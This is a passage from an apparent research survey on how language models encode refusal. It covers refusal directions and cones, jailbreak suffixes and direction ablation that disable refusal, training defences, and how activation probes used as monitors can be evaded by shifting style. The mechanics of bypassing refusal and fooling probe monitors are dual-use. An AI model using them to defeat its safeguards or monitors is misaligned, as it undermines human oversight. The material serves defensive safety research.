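The coefficients are changes in log-odds. In Qwen, a suffix push one standard deviation above average multiplies the odds of success by e^3.05, or about 21, if the other measurements are average. In Llama 3.2, the factor is about 3. Marginal R² is the share of variation that the measurements and their products explain without the baselines. Adding the baselines raises this share to between 0.66 and 0.87. In Llama 3.2, most of the explained variation comes from differences between individual requests and suffixes that these measurements don't capture.

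The study also plotted cosine similarity with the refusal direction across layers, averaged over harmful requests. Similarity was highest without a suffix. For each model, the three least successful suffixes lowered it slightly, and the three most successful lowered it much more. Because the plot compares only these extremes, it doesn't show how closely success follows similarity for the thousands of suffixes in between.

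### What a single benign direction predicts

Suppose a model refuses whenever an activation's component along r exceeds some threshold t. A suffix then works when

refusal connectivity − suffix push < t

If only the component along r mattered, movement perpendicular to r would make no difference. The regression results are roughly consistent with this. On its own, orthogonal shift predicted success in all four models, with coefficients from 0.08 to 2.54. Once the regression included push, the coefficient on orthogonal shift had an absolute value of at most 0.78 and was negative in two models. Suffixes that move an activation a long way tend to move it both along r and perpendicular to r, and most of the predictive power comes from the movement along r. But the remaining effect of orthogonal shift is statistically significant in every model, so a strict threshold on one component is too simple.

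The threshold rule also predicts that requests with higher refusal connectivity are harder to jailbreak. The coefficient on refusal connectivity has the expected sign in all four models, but in Llama 3.2 it is too small to distinguish from zero. In Vicuna, refusal connectivity has the largest effect, larger than that of push.

If a given suffix pushes every request by a similar amount, some requests should be vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes should work on many requests. The study found both patterns. It also found suffixes that failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. That can happen under the same rule if the original request needed a larger push than the others.

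If harmful and harmless requests differ along one direction, the similarity of two requests should have little effect on whether a suffix made for one works on the other, because the same push works on both. In the study, similarity was indeed a poor predictor of this transfer, with a marginal R² between 0.000 and 0.048. This counts against the idea that each suffix exploits something specific to one topic. It is weaker evidence for a single direction, since a suffix could also work regardless of topic by drawing attention away from the request or by pushing along several directions at once. When similarity was measured with the model's own activations, an increase of one standard deviation still raised the odds of transfer by a factor of about 1.9 in Qwen and Llama 2.

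If harmful and harmless requests differ along a single direction, successful attacks should also move activations nearly parallel to −r. Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*. They tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B with suffixes from a gradient search, prompts rewritten by another model, prompts from an evolutionary search and templates written by people. At most layers, the average shift from a successful attack had a cosine similarity with −r well above chance but well below 1. At a cosine of 0.5, for instance, only a quarter of the shift's squared length would lie along r. The attacks share a component along −r, but much of the change they cause in activations is in other directions.

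### Whether the push causes the jailbreak

The regression cannot show that push causes success. A suffix might make the model comply in some other way, and the component along r might fall simply because the model is no longer going to refuse. This is a serious possibility, since Mishra and colleagues found that harm scores taken just before the reply largely reflect whether the model will refuse.

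Yu and colleagues tested whether the shift along r caused the attacks to succeed. For prompts that had succeeded, they reset the component along r to its average on the original harmful requests and left the rest of each activation unchanged. Success rates dropped sharply for all four attacks on all three models, so the perpendicular part of the shift was not enough to keep the attacks working.

Resetting the component might induce refusal whatever the attack had done, just as adding r makes models refuse harmless requests. The test would then show only that a strong refusal signal can override an attack. But the same intervention barely changed scores on MT-Bench, a test of ordinary conversation, with Llama-3-8B falling from 7.24 to 7.07 out of 10. This small drop is hard to explain if the model had begun refusing everything. It is also hard to reconcile with the yoga example, unless the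 two interventions differ in strength or in how they affect ordinary requests. The test makes it likely that r plays a causal role, but it doesn't settle whether the attacks work only through r.

### Training models with the direction removed

If many attacks exploit the same weak point, strengthening it should protect a model against all of them, including attacks not used in training. Yu and colleagues based refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) on this idea. Without using any attack prompts, they trained models to refuse harmful requests while removing the refusal direction from the activations about half the time. They recomputed the direction every four training steps because training changes it.

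ReFAT lowered the success rate of all four attacks on all three models. The table compares ReFAT with ordinary refusal training on the same data and with continuous adversarial training, which perturbs the input embeddings without using r. Each figure is the percentage of harmful requests for which the attack succeeded.

| Model and attack | Original | Refusal training | Continuous adversarial training | ReFAT |
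|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, suffix search | 27.1 | 28.3 | 11.8 | 13.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, direction removed | 53.3 | 50.8 | 36.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B, suffix search | 63.5 | 57.5 | 19.9 | 16.6 |
| Mistral-7B, direction removed | 85.6 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B, suffix search | 61.4 | 54.7 | 14.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-7B, direction removed | 92.8 | 44.2 | 64.4 | 18.8 |

The comparison with refusal training supports the idea of a shared weak point, since the extra protection came from removing the direction during training rather than from the additional examples of refusal. But continuous adversarial training protected almost as well against suffixes while leaving the models far more exposed to removal of the direction. A model can therefore resist most suffixes and still depend heavily on r, so resistance to suffixes is poor evidence about the geometry. Some attacks also still worked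 after ReFAT, including several suffixes that made Llama-3 answer in another language or in very colloquial English, unlike the text used to compute r.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, removed the direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training, a method they call DeepRefusal. They also trained the model to return to refusing after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful reply. Together, the two steps cut attack success by about 95% across four models. On Llama-3-8B, suffix search succeeded 62% of the time after plain refusal training, 50% with either step alone and 2% with both. If r were the only weak point, removing it during training should have been enough. It nearly was against CodeAttack, which presents requests as code, where removal alone lowered attack success from 59% after plain refusal training to 5%. The full method did much worse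 against CodeAttack on Mistral, where the attack still succeeded 73.5% of the time.

Xie and colleagues also found that, on Llama-3-8B, training with one fixed direction for all layers gave much better protection than training with a separate direction for each layer. When they recomputed r on the trained model and removed it, harmful requests succeeded 0.2% of the time with the fixed direction and 77.4% with separate ones. This suggests that r plays a similar role at many depths. The protection wasn't always complete. In Llama-2 7B, removing the original direction no longer worked after training, but removing a recomputed one still let 36.9% of harmful requests succeed. Refusal had moved to a new direction, where it was still partly concentrated.

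Training a model to withstand attacks on one direction can also protect it from attacks on others. On the original Llama-3-8B, an attack using a set of mutually orthogonal refusal directions (part of a "refusal cone") succeeded on 90.6% of requests, almost as often as an attack using r. After DeepRefusal training, it succeeded on none. The high success rate on the original model is evidence against a strict single direction, and the drop to zero suggests that DeepRefusal does more than strengthen the model along r.

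Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, suggest that models may have several refusal features but still a single weak point, because the features don't back one another up and suppressing one is enough to stop refusal. They confirmed that removing r disabled refusal in four models, and found that six kinds of jailbreak all reduced r's activation, by up to 83%. They then trained models in rounds, each time finding a direction that controlled refusal, removing it along with all the earlier ones, and training the model to refuse without them.

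The resulting models had several directions that could each cause refusal independently, and the six attacks succeeded only 1.6% of the time on average. A model can therefore refuse without depending on a single direction.

### Why refusal might be concentrated

The concentration may come partly from the wording of refusals. Many training examples begin with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry", so training pushes the activations for very different requests toward the same next token. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied this in OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, using a measure called stable rank. For a matrix M with singular values σ_1 ≥ σ_2 ≥ …, it is

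(σ_1² + σ_2² + …) / σ_1²

Stable rank is 1 when all the rows of M lie along one direction, and it rises as they spread over more directions. For the matrix that records the first token of each training refusal, stable rank equals one divided by the frequency of the most common token, so it is 1 if every refusal starts with the same token and 10 if the refusals are split evenly among ten first tokens.

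Labunets found that training with more varied openings raised the stable rank of the resulting changes in activations and made refusal harder to remove by ablating a single vector. The average of these changes partly aligned with the refusal direction. At least in this model, some of the low-dimensional structure reflects how developers taught the model to refuse, not necessarily how it represents harm.

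This is consistent with the finding that base models already distinguish harmful from harmless requests along r. Safety training could make refusal depend far more heavily on a direction that already carries some information about harm. A universal input that pushes activations against r would then exploit that dependence, and a probe trained on r would have the same weakness even if the model also represented harm along other directions.

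## The view that refusal depends on several independent directions

Removing r stops many models from refusing, but other directions may have the same effect. Arditi and colleagues compared mean activations, whereas Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched activation space directly and found regions in which every direction controls refusal. If these directions belong to separate mechanisms, a universal evasion input must either affect several of those mechanisms or exploit one that refusal requires.

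### Concept cones

Take N vectors b_1, …, b_N, each of length 1 and perpendicular to the others. Their concept cone is the set of all their non-negative combinations, excluding the zero vector:

R_N = { λ_1 b_1 + λ_2 b_2 + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ_i ≥ 0 }

A line through the origin contains both r and −r, which have opposite effects on refusal when added. A cone with N = 1 is half of that line. With N = 2, it is a quarter of a plane, and every direction in that quarter should strengthen refusal. The whole plane, a two-dimensional subspace, also contains b_1 − b_2, which strengthens one contribution to refusal and weakens the other. In general, a cone covers 1/2^N of the directions in its subspace, or 1/32 when N = 5.

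To find a cone, Wollschläger and colleagues started from random vectors and adjusted them by gradient descent until they passed three tests. Ablating a direction should stop refusals of harmful requests, adding it should cause refusals of harmless ones, and ablating it should leave replies to harmless requests almost unchanged. The search applied these tests to the basis vectors and to random samples from the cone, so that the directions between the basis vectors would have the same effects.

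They then drew 256 directions from each cone, ablated them one at a time and measured how often the model answered harmful requests. Every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, had refusal cones of up to five dimensions. As the number of dimensions rose, more of the sampled directions had little effect. In Gemma 2 2B, the weakest directions became much less effective at the fifth dimension. A cone's dimension therefore depends on how many weak directions one accepts, so it is not an exact count of mechanisms.

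Within the Qwen 2.5 family, quality fell fastest in the smallest models. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models have more room for perpendicular directions that each control refusal. An activation contains 1,536 numbers in the 1.5B model and 5,120 in the 14B model.

The directions also seem to affect different requests. For each request, the researchers sampled several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and recorded the most effective one. As a control, they ablated a single direction and sampled the same number of replies at random. With few samples, the cone directions stopped more refusals than the control, but with many, the randomness of the replies mattered more than the choice of direction.

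### Why perpendicular directions can depend on each other

The directions in a cone might all be imperfect copies of a single direction, r̂. Suppose refusal depends only on the refusal signal along r̂. Ablating a unit basis vector b then directly removes a share (b·r̂)² of that signal. These shares add up to at most 1 for perpendicular vectors, so at least one basis vector of a five-dimensional cone removes 20% or less. If ablating that vector still stops most refusals, its direct overlap with r̂ is probably not the reason.

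Two directions that are perpendicular at one layer can still affect each other at a later one. Suppose b and r̂ are perpendicular, and a layer reads the component along b and writes a proportional amount along r̂. Ablating b before that layer also removes what the layer would have written along r̂.

Wollschläger and colleagues found this kind of dependence. They searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to r, then measured the cosine similarity of both directions with the activations on 128 harmful instructions. Ablating either direction lowered the activations' similarity with the other in later layers. A direction perpendicular to r can thus control refusal partly by changing how closely later activations align with r.

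They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer l considered,

cos(x_l, λ) = cos(x_l without μ, λ)

cos(x_l, μ) = cos(x_l without λ, μ)

Here "x_l without μ" is the activation at layer l when μ is ablated there and at all earlier layers. Ablating one direction must not change the expression of the other, even indirectly through non-linear layers. In practice, the search penalised differences between the two sides of each equation over the first 90% of layers. The resulting directions are only approximately independent and may still interact in the last 10%.

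The researchers found several such directions, each independent of r and of those before it. All of them stopped refusals far more often than random vectors did, but the later ones had weaker effects. Results also varied widely between runs, so they fitted five candidates for each direction and kept the best.

Combining the directions gives better evidence that they do different things. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating each additional independent direction made the model answer more harmful requests, although the gains shrank after the fourth. Ablating several mean-difference directions from different layers worked no better than ablating one, so removing more directions probably doesn't always help, though the mean-difference directions may overlap a great deal. It took four independent directions to do better than r alone, so r is still the most effective single direction of those compared in that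 model.

Ablating just one of the directions often prevented refusal, which fits Coalson and Hong's account that the remaining refusal features don't compensate when one is removed.

### Predicting which jailbreaks succeed

If every jailbreak exploited the same direction, a probe trained to predict whether some methods succeed should also work on others. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* with 10,800 jailbreak attempts, covering 35 methods and 300 harmful requests. The methods included prompts with many examples, instructions to begin the reply in a certain way, and text with digits in place of letters. The probes read activations at the last token of the prompt and predicted whether the model would comply, not whether the request was harmful.

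On methods included in the training data, probe accuracy was above 80% for three of the five models and at least 70% for the other two, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of training in turn. Accuracy on the omitted method averaged under 70% for most models and often fell below 50%. This held for linear probes and for two kinds of non-linear probe.

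The exception was Ministral 8B, which Kirch and colleagues describe as lacking safety fine-tuning. All its probes worked considerably better on unseen jailbreak methods. Safety training might make jailbreaks depend on different features, but one model is little evidence for that.

The poor transfer is evidence against a single direction that determines success for every method. It is compatible with the earlier finding that a push against r predicts which suffixes work, because that study compared suffixes only with one another. Some held-out tests were small, however. In Llama 3.2 3B, even the most successful method worked on only 14% of requests, or about 42 of 300. The probes may also have learned the format of the attacks they were trained on, in which case their failure is weaker evidence about the model's mechanisms.

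### How the effective directions differ between models

*SKIN-DEEP* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing a direction in six models. One was to take the leading principal component, the direction along which activations vary most. The table gives the percentage of 100 harmful requests that each model refused after one direction was ablated at one layer.

| Model | No ablation | Leading principal component | Mean difference | Random direction |
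|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86 | 84 | 68 | 86 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 31 | 8 | 13 | 28 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 22 | 17 | 6 | 21 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96 | 93 | 92 | 96 |

The mean difference had the clearest effect in Qwen and SOLAR and none in Llama, where the leading principal component worked instead. Both directions worked in Mistral v0.2. No direction had a statistically clear effect in the last two models. These results don't contradict those of Arditi and colleagues, who made a much larger change by ablating r at every layer. Llama also refused only 14 requests to begin with, which left little room for a decrease. But the comparison shows that the mean difference is not always the direction that matters most at a given layer.

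Other comparisons also found differences between models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, removing r from one layer's weights ended refusal in two model families but only halved it in a third. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) traced r to the parts of the model that write it. In four models, 28% to 48% of the earlier components accounted for nearly all the effect of ablating r. Removing r from only the remaining components did almost nothing in Gemma 2 2B and Phi-4 Mini but had a noticeable effect in Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3 4B, so some models write even this one direction redundantly.

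Size may matter too. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) repeated the cone search on newer models and compared it with a faster method. That method fits a non-linear classifier to activations from harmful and harmless requests and ranks directions by how strongly the classifier's output changes along them. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered after ablation.

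| Model | Mean difference | Cone, 1 direction | Cone, 5 directions | Classifier, 1 direction | Classifier, 5 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65 | 67 | 72 | 77 | 96 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 80 | 76 | 79 | 73 | 94 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 51 | 52 | 56 | 52 | 92 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7 | 23 | 34 | 20 | 73 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 6 | – | – | 6 | 19 |

Ablating one direction was enough to make the smallest model comply with most requests, but the 8B and 14B versions of Qwen 3 with very few. Ablating up to ten random directions had no effect on refusal in those two models, so the increase in compliance in the 8B model did not come from general damage. The smallest model's results are harder to interpret because random ablations also made it more compliant. Even five directions had little effect in the 14B model, so refusal there may involve more directions, or both methods may have missed the important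 ones.

The Qwen 3 models reason in text before they answer, which may add refusal directions. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found little similarity between the refusal direction at the end of the prompt and the one within the model's reasoning. That could reflect two mechanisms, or a single decision that the model represents differently as it reasons.

### Boundaries with several faces

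A monitor can allow for several mechanisms by using several linear probes at the same layer and flagging an activation if any of them fires. The activations it accepts then form a polytope, a region with one flat face for each probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) took models that comply with harmful requests and trained them to keep their activations on the harmless side of a boundary. It compared a 16-faced boundary with a single plane as the training signal.

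With frozen probes, the number of faces made no important difference. The models satisfied the probes completely but kept producing harmful replies, with scores above 0.40 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. Updating the probes during training reduced harmfulness substantially. On a version of Llama 3 8B that no longer refuses, the 16-faced boundary reduced it further than the single plane did at the same level of general ability. Both had detected harmful activations about equally well before training, so boundaries that classify the same data equally well can still constrain a model differently.

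The 16-faced boundary in the harmfulness comparison also used non-linear features, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of the extra faces. A parallel experiment on honesty can, because it used only linear boundaries. It tested whether Qwen3-14B contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Honesty was 0.47 before training, 0.63 after training against one linear probe and 0.75 after training against a linear polytope, so the extra faces helped without non-linear features. This is plausibly because a model can satisfy one plane by shifting its activations along one direction, whereas several faces rule out more of the ways to lower the score without changing behaviour.

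A universal shift normally exists even with 16 faces, because 16 weight vectors in a space of several thousand dimensions are usually linearly independent. Such a shift is impossible only when faces oppose each other. Suppose a monitor accepts values between −1 and 1 along a line, and two harmful requests have the values 3 and −3. A shift of −3 moves the first request to 0, within the accepted range, but moves the second to −6, and no other single shift brings both into the range.

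### What one input would have to change

Suppose now that harmful requests produce high readings along N perpendicular directions, and that hiding a request means lowering each reading by c. The shift

v = −c (b_1 + b_2 + … + b_N)

lowers them all, and its length is c√N. With five directions the shift is about 2.2 times as long as with one. It is also the same for every request, so it is just as universal as a shift along −r. The success of a universal input is therefore no proof that there is only one direction.

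A real input might not need to push along each direction separately. The suffix that Arditi and colleagues studied drew attention heads away from the request. If less information about the request reaches the last token, the harm signal there could weaken along every direction at once.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether text can affect one of the additional directions. They used an automated search for suffixes that both made the model comply and reduced the expression of the first direction independent of r. The suffixes greatly reduced the direction's expression and led to compliance on 36% of requests, about the same rate as ablating the direction. Ordinary tokens can therefore affect this direction. But the search targeted it deliberately, so we can't infer from this result how many directions a typical universal input moves.

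Suppose a monitor has a separate probe for each refusal mechanism. If refusal fails when any one mechanism fails, an input may produce compliance while changing only one probe's reading. To evade the monitor, it would have to change every probe's reading.

Yu and colleagues stopped attacks by resetting the component along r, but this doesn't show that the attacks work through one mechanism. Since r may contain part of each mechanism, the reset could have partly restored several at once. Resetting each independent direction separately would be more informative.

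### Whether the search created the extra directions

Defenders of the one-direction view can object that the cones are an artefact of the search method. Wollschläger and colleagues generated the target replies by ablating or adding r, then used gradient descent to look for other vectors that reproduce them. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this search might find many ways to reproduce the effect of r, including some that the model never uses on its own. The independence condition and the gains from combining directions make this less likely, but both tests used directions optimised towards the same replies.

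Winninger's results give the objection some support. In Qwen 3 8B, adding the first direction from the classifier method caused refusals. Adding the second caused refusals for some sentences but soon made the output incoherent, and the other three had little or no effect. Ablating the later directions without the first was much less effective. The later directions contribute to refusal in some way, but they don't behave like r.

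*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) examines how many dimensions are needed to control refusal. It calls a behaviour t-dimensional if control improves up to t directions and then levels off, both when the directions are added and when they are ablated. By this measure, refusal of harmful requests was one-dimensional in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. Yet different ways of extracting the direction gave distinct vectors that worked about equally well. One dimension can therefore be enough for control even when several directions would each work, so this result is compatible with the cones.

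The one-dimensional result did not extend to refusals in general. When Wang and colleagues instructed the models to refuse everything, even five directions did not reliably control refusal, and the directions for harmful requests had little effect. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found a similar contrast between harmful requests that models refuse and harmless ones they refuse by mistake. It took substantially more principal components to explain 80% of the variance in activations for the harmless requests.

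*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* offers a way to reconcile these findings. Its directions for 11 categories of refusal partly overlapped, typically with cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating any one of them reversed at most 14% of refusals on a common set of harmful prompts, while ablating one direction computed from a mixture of all the categories reversed 81%. Sparse autoencoders also revealed a small core of features common to many categories, and others specific to a topic or style of refusal. A single direction may work well because it captures this common core, even though refusal also involves other features.

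Some evidence for multiple directions comes from methods that did not use r to generate replies. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analysed how the activations of Llama 3.1 8B changed when it was trained to refuse a range of jailbreaks. One dominant direction predicted refusal, while smaller, perpendicular ones responded to features such as role-play or a hypothetical setting. One of the smaller directions responded to imaginary scenarios combined with a request for an agreeable opening, a pattern common in PAIR prompts. Ablating it stopped the model from refusing PAIR prompts but did not change how it handled other attacks. Because this direction has such a narrow function, it is hard to dismiss as an imitation of r. However, the training data included those jailbreaks, so models trained on other data may not have this direction.

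Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that using the same target replies for every direction may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. They also can't rule out that other regions of activation space also control refusal. The search may therefore have missed real mechanisms, and it may also have found spurious ones.

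## The view that probes fail because they read surface cues

A probe's weights may not point along anything the model uses to recognise harm or to refuse, although the previous two views assume that they do. Fitting can use any difference between the harmful and harmless examples, which usually come from separate collections with different authors, wording and sentence forms. An input that evades a probe relying on these differences may reveal little about the model.

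### Separating content from form

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested this view on seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. They trained each classifier on the last layer's activations at the last token, using one set of harmful requests and one set of harmless ones. The classifiers were more than 98% accurate on unseen examples from the same sets.

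They then applied probes trained with Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, to three new data sets without changing the probes. Dolly, like Alpaca, contains ordinary instructions. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, so accuracy on those two is the percentage of requests the probe flagged. The table gives results for two of the fourteen combinations of model and harmful training set.

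| Model and harmful training set | Familiar data | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

No probe flagged more than 30.5% of HarmBench or 43.4% of AdvBench. Rates near zero suggest that some cue led the probes to treat harmful requests as harmless, and sentence form is a plausible candidate. The harmful training sets consist largely of questions and Alpaca largely of instructions, so a probe could separate them by treating questions as harmful. It would then fail to flag most of AdvBench, whose requests are instructions. But these results are for one threshold, and the probes may have ranked the new requests better than the percentages suggest.

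On familiar data, a naive Bayes classifier did almost as well as the probes. It scores a text by how often its words and short phrases occur in each class, and its accuracy was 84% to 100%, usually above 95%. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports a similar result for toxicity and jailbreak data, where a text-only classifier had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98. High accuracy on such data is therefore no evidence either way about whether a probe relies only on words, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

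To find out what the probes relied on, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with harmless content while keeping the request's grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Across models and data sets, the probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless sentences. When GPT-4o paraphrased the sentences to change their form, most of the false alarms disappeared. The table gives the percentage of harmless sentences flagged by probes trained with Alpaca.

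| Model | AdvBench, same form | AdvBench, paraphrased | HarmBench, same form | HarmBench, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 75.6 | 17.3 | 75.5 | 9.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4 | 4.0 | 79.0 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 73.6 | 0.2 | 63.5 | 0.0 |

This is the study's best evidence, because it changes content and form separately. But it doesn't identify the cue, since paraphrasing changes many features of a sentence at once. The cue could be as trivial as punctuation. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, points out that AdvBench requests all end with a full stop and Alpaca instructions usually don't, which is enough to separate the two sets almost perfectly. A probe at the last token could easily pick up such a cue, which would still be there if the content changed.

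Individual words also affected the probes' results. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which includes questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Wang and colleagues found the same weakness at every depth they tested. In three models, first-layer probes were already 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data, although the model has done little processing by then. Probes at the first, middle and last layers all flagged less than half of AdvBench.

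Three of the models could make the distinction that the probes missed. When asked directly whether a request was harmful, they were right at least 96.5% of the time on each data set, including AdvBench and HarmBench.

### Weights that mix harm with style

A probe could fail in all these ways even if the activations represent harm perfectly. Suppose, for example, that an activation has two coordinates, the first for harm and the second for style. In the training data, every harmless request is at (0, 0) and every harmful one at (1, 2). The boundary with the widest margin has weights w = (1, 2) and a threshold of 2.5.

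| Request | Activation | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, familiar style | (1, 2) | 5 | Yes |
| Harmless, same style | (0, 2) | 4 | Yes |
| Harmless, paraphrased | (0, 0) | 0 | No |
| Harmful, new style | (1, 0) | 1 | No |

The probe classifies its training data perfectly, but it flags the harmless sentence written in the familiar style and misses the harmful request written in a new style. A probe with weights (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.5 would classify all four inputs correctly, but nothing in the training data favours it. The experiment with replaced content is therefore evidence about the probe's weights, and it does not show what else the activations contain.

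The example also suggests a different explanation of universal evasion. Reducing the style coordinate of a familiar harmful request by 1.5 lowers its score from 5 to 2, so the probe misses it even though its harm coordinate hasn't changed. Removing the harm completely instead lowers the score only to 4, and the probe still flags the request. The most effective benign direction for this probe is mostly a style direction. If the harmful training requests share a style whatever their topic, the same shift hides all of them, however many directions the model uses for harm.

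### Probes compared with text-only classifiers

If a probe reads only surface cues, it should do no better than a classifier that uses only the text. Tsatsos made this comparison on XSTest, which contains harmless and harmful prompts that use the same alarming words. The probes were tested on types of prompt absent from their training data, so they couldn't simply memorise the words. The best text-only classifier, which counted short sequences of characters, had an AUROC of 0.73. The probes beat it by an average of 0.15 to 0.20, depending on the model, so they do read something beyond the words.

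On a second set, from the OR-Bench benchmark, the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The benchmark includes 1,319 harmless prompts written to sound harmful and 655 toxic ones. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Some of the flagged harmless prompts may be mislabelled, since the labels come from OR-Bench's own moderation process. Even so, the probes seem to respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds.

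### How a direction can rotate without hurting the probe

Tsatsos applied each base model's probe to two successors, one trained on the written reasoning of a stronger model and one trained to follow instructions. The probes' AUROC barely changed, even though the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

Both can be true because a probe responds only to movement along w. Suppose the two class means are 10 units apart along w in the base model, and further training moves them 7 units apart in a perpendicular direction. The line between the means has turned by about 35° (tan 35° ≈ 7/10). But the means are still 10 units apart along w, so the probe separates the classes as well as before, as long as the spread of scores within each class hasn't changed.

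A new probe could also use the extra 7 units. If both classes form round clouds of equal size, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation d' available in the successor, where θ is the angle of rotation. At 35 degrees this fraction is 82%, which would only reduce an AUROC of 0.93 to about 0.89. In the four models trained on reasoning, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% predicted from the angles. This may be because the clouds are not round, or because some of the rotation is in directions that add little useful separation. The result is tentative because it comes from only four models and the margins of error are wide.

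Larger rotations can make detection much worse. Llorente-Saguer ran a similar test on small models, most of them with about a billion parameters. In three families, instruction tuning rotated the harm direction by 17 to 39 degrees, and the base model's direction lost at most 0.010 in AUROC on the tuned model. In Gemma 3, the direction rotated by 73 degrees and AUROC fell by 0.057, to 0.922. The share of harmful requests detected at a 1% false-alarm rate fell from 75% to 17.5%. A direction computed on the tuned model worked well, so the model still contained the information needed to detect harmful requests.

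A probe that transfers successfully could be detecting either harm or style. As a control, Tsatsos computed 38 directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How". These rotated by similar amounts when models were trained on reasoning, so a probe that relies on a style cue might transfer just as well. Arditi and colleagues found that base models already distinguish harmful from harmless requests, but the models may be detecting how harmful requests are usually worded.

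### Whether different data sets give the same direction

If every harmful data set gave the same direction, that direction would be unlikely to come from the style of any one of them. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) compared directions across data sets while studying a way to improve probes. In this method, the monitor adds a short instruction after the user's request, asking the model to classify the request as malicious or benign. The monitor reads the activations at the end of the instruction and then discards the instruction, so the reply to the user doesn't change.

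For each set of attacks, they computed the direction from a shared pool of harmless prompts to the attacks. In Gemma 4 12B, these directions were nearly perpendicular, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.18. Adding the classification instruction raised the mean to 0.90. They also computed a direction from all but one of the attack sets and tested it on the remaining one. In Gemma, the instruction raised the AUROC on this test from 0.74 to 0.93. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.5 9B scored 0.93 and 0.96 without the instruction, so their directions seem to have been aligned already.

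The Gemma figures fit the idea of mixed weights. If the earlier example has a third coordinate for a second style, two data sets could give the directions (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2). These have the same harm component and unrelated styles, and their cosine similarity is 0.2. If each style component shrinks from 2 to 1/3, the similarity rises to 0.9. In these terms, without the instruction, the part specific to each data set is about twice as long as the shared part, and with the instruction it is about a third as long.

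The shared part could be any feature that all the attack sets have and the harmless pool lacks, rather than harm itself. Two of the study's findings are reasons for caution. In Gemma, any appended text raised the AUROC to about 0.93, including an unrelated fact about the ocean, so much of the improvement may come from reading the activations at a different token. Where a probe reads can matter a great deal. Llorente-Saguer found that two ways of combining the same prompts' activations, at the same layer, gave harm directions about 73 degrees apart. Also, in Llama and Gemma, asking the model to choose between the unexplained labels "A" and "B" improved the AUROC of trained probes about as much as asking it to choose between "malicious" and "benign". The real labels helped mainly at a strict threshold. David and Fomin do not claim that their probes read true harmfulness.

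The angle between the directions that different data sets give affects which probes should fail on the same input. In the three-coordinate example, a shift along the first style has no effect on a probe with weights (1, 0, 2). An input that evades one probe by changing style should therefore have little effect on a probe trained on a different data set, unless the two data sets have similar styles. If the data sets give nearly the same direction, as they seem to in Llama and Qwen, one shift could defeat probes trained on any of them.

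### Style features that affect safety readings

A style direction matters only if it contributes to the reading in a real model. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) found a style feature that contributes to refusal, but they didn't test its effect on a harm probe. They used a sparse autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B to identify the feature, which is active on imperative verbs. Amplifying it at an early layer increased the activation's component along the refusal direction. The model then refused every harmful request that it had previously answered when the request was phrased in other grammatical forms. It also refused about half to two-thirds of the harmless requests on sensitive topics that it had answered in those forms.

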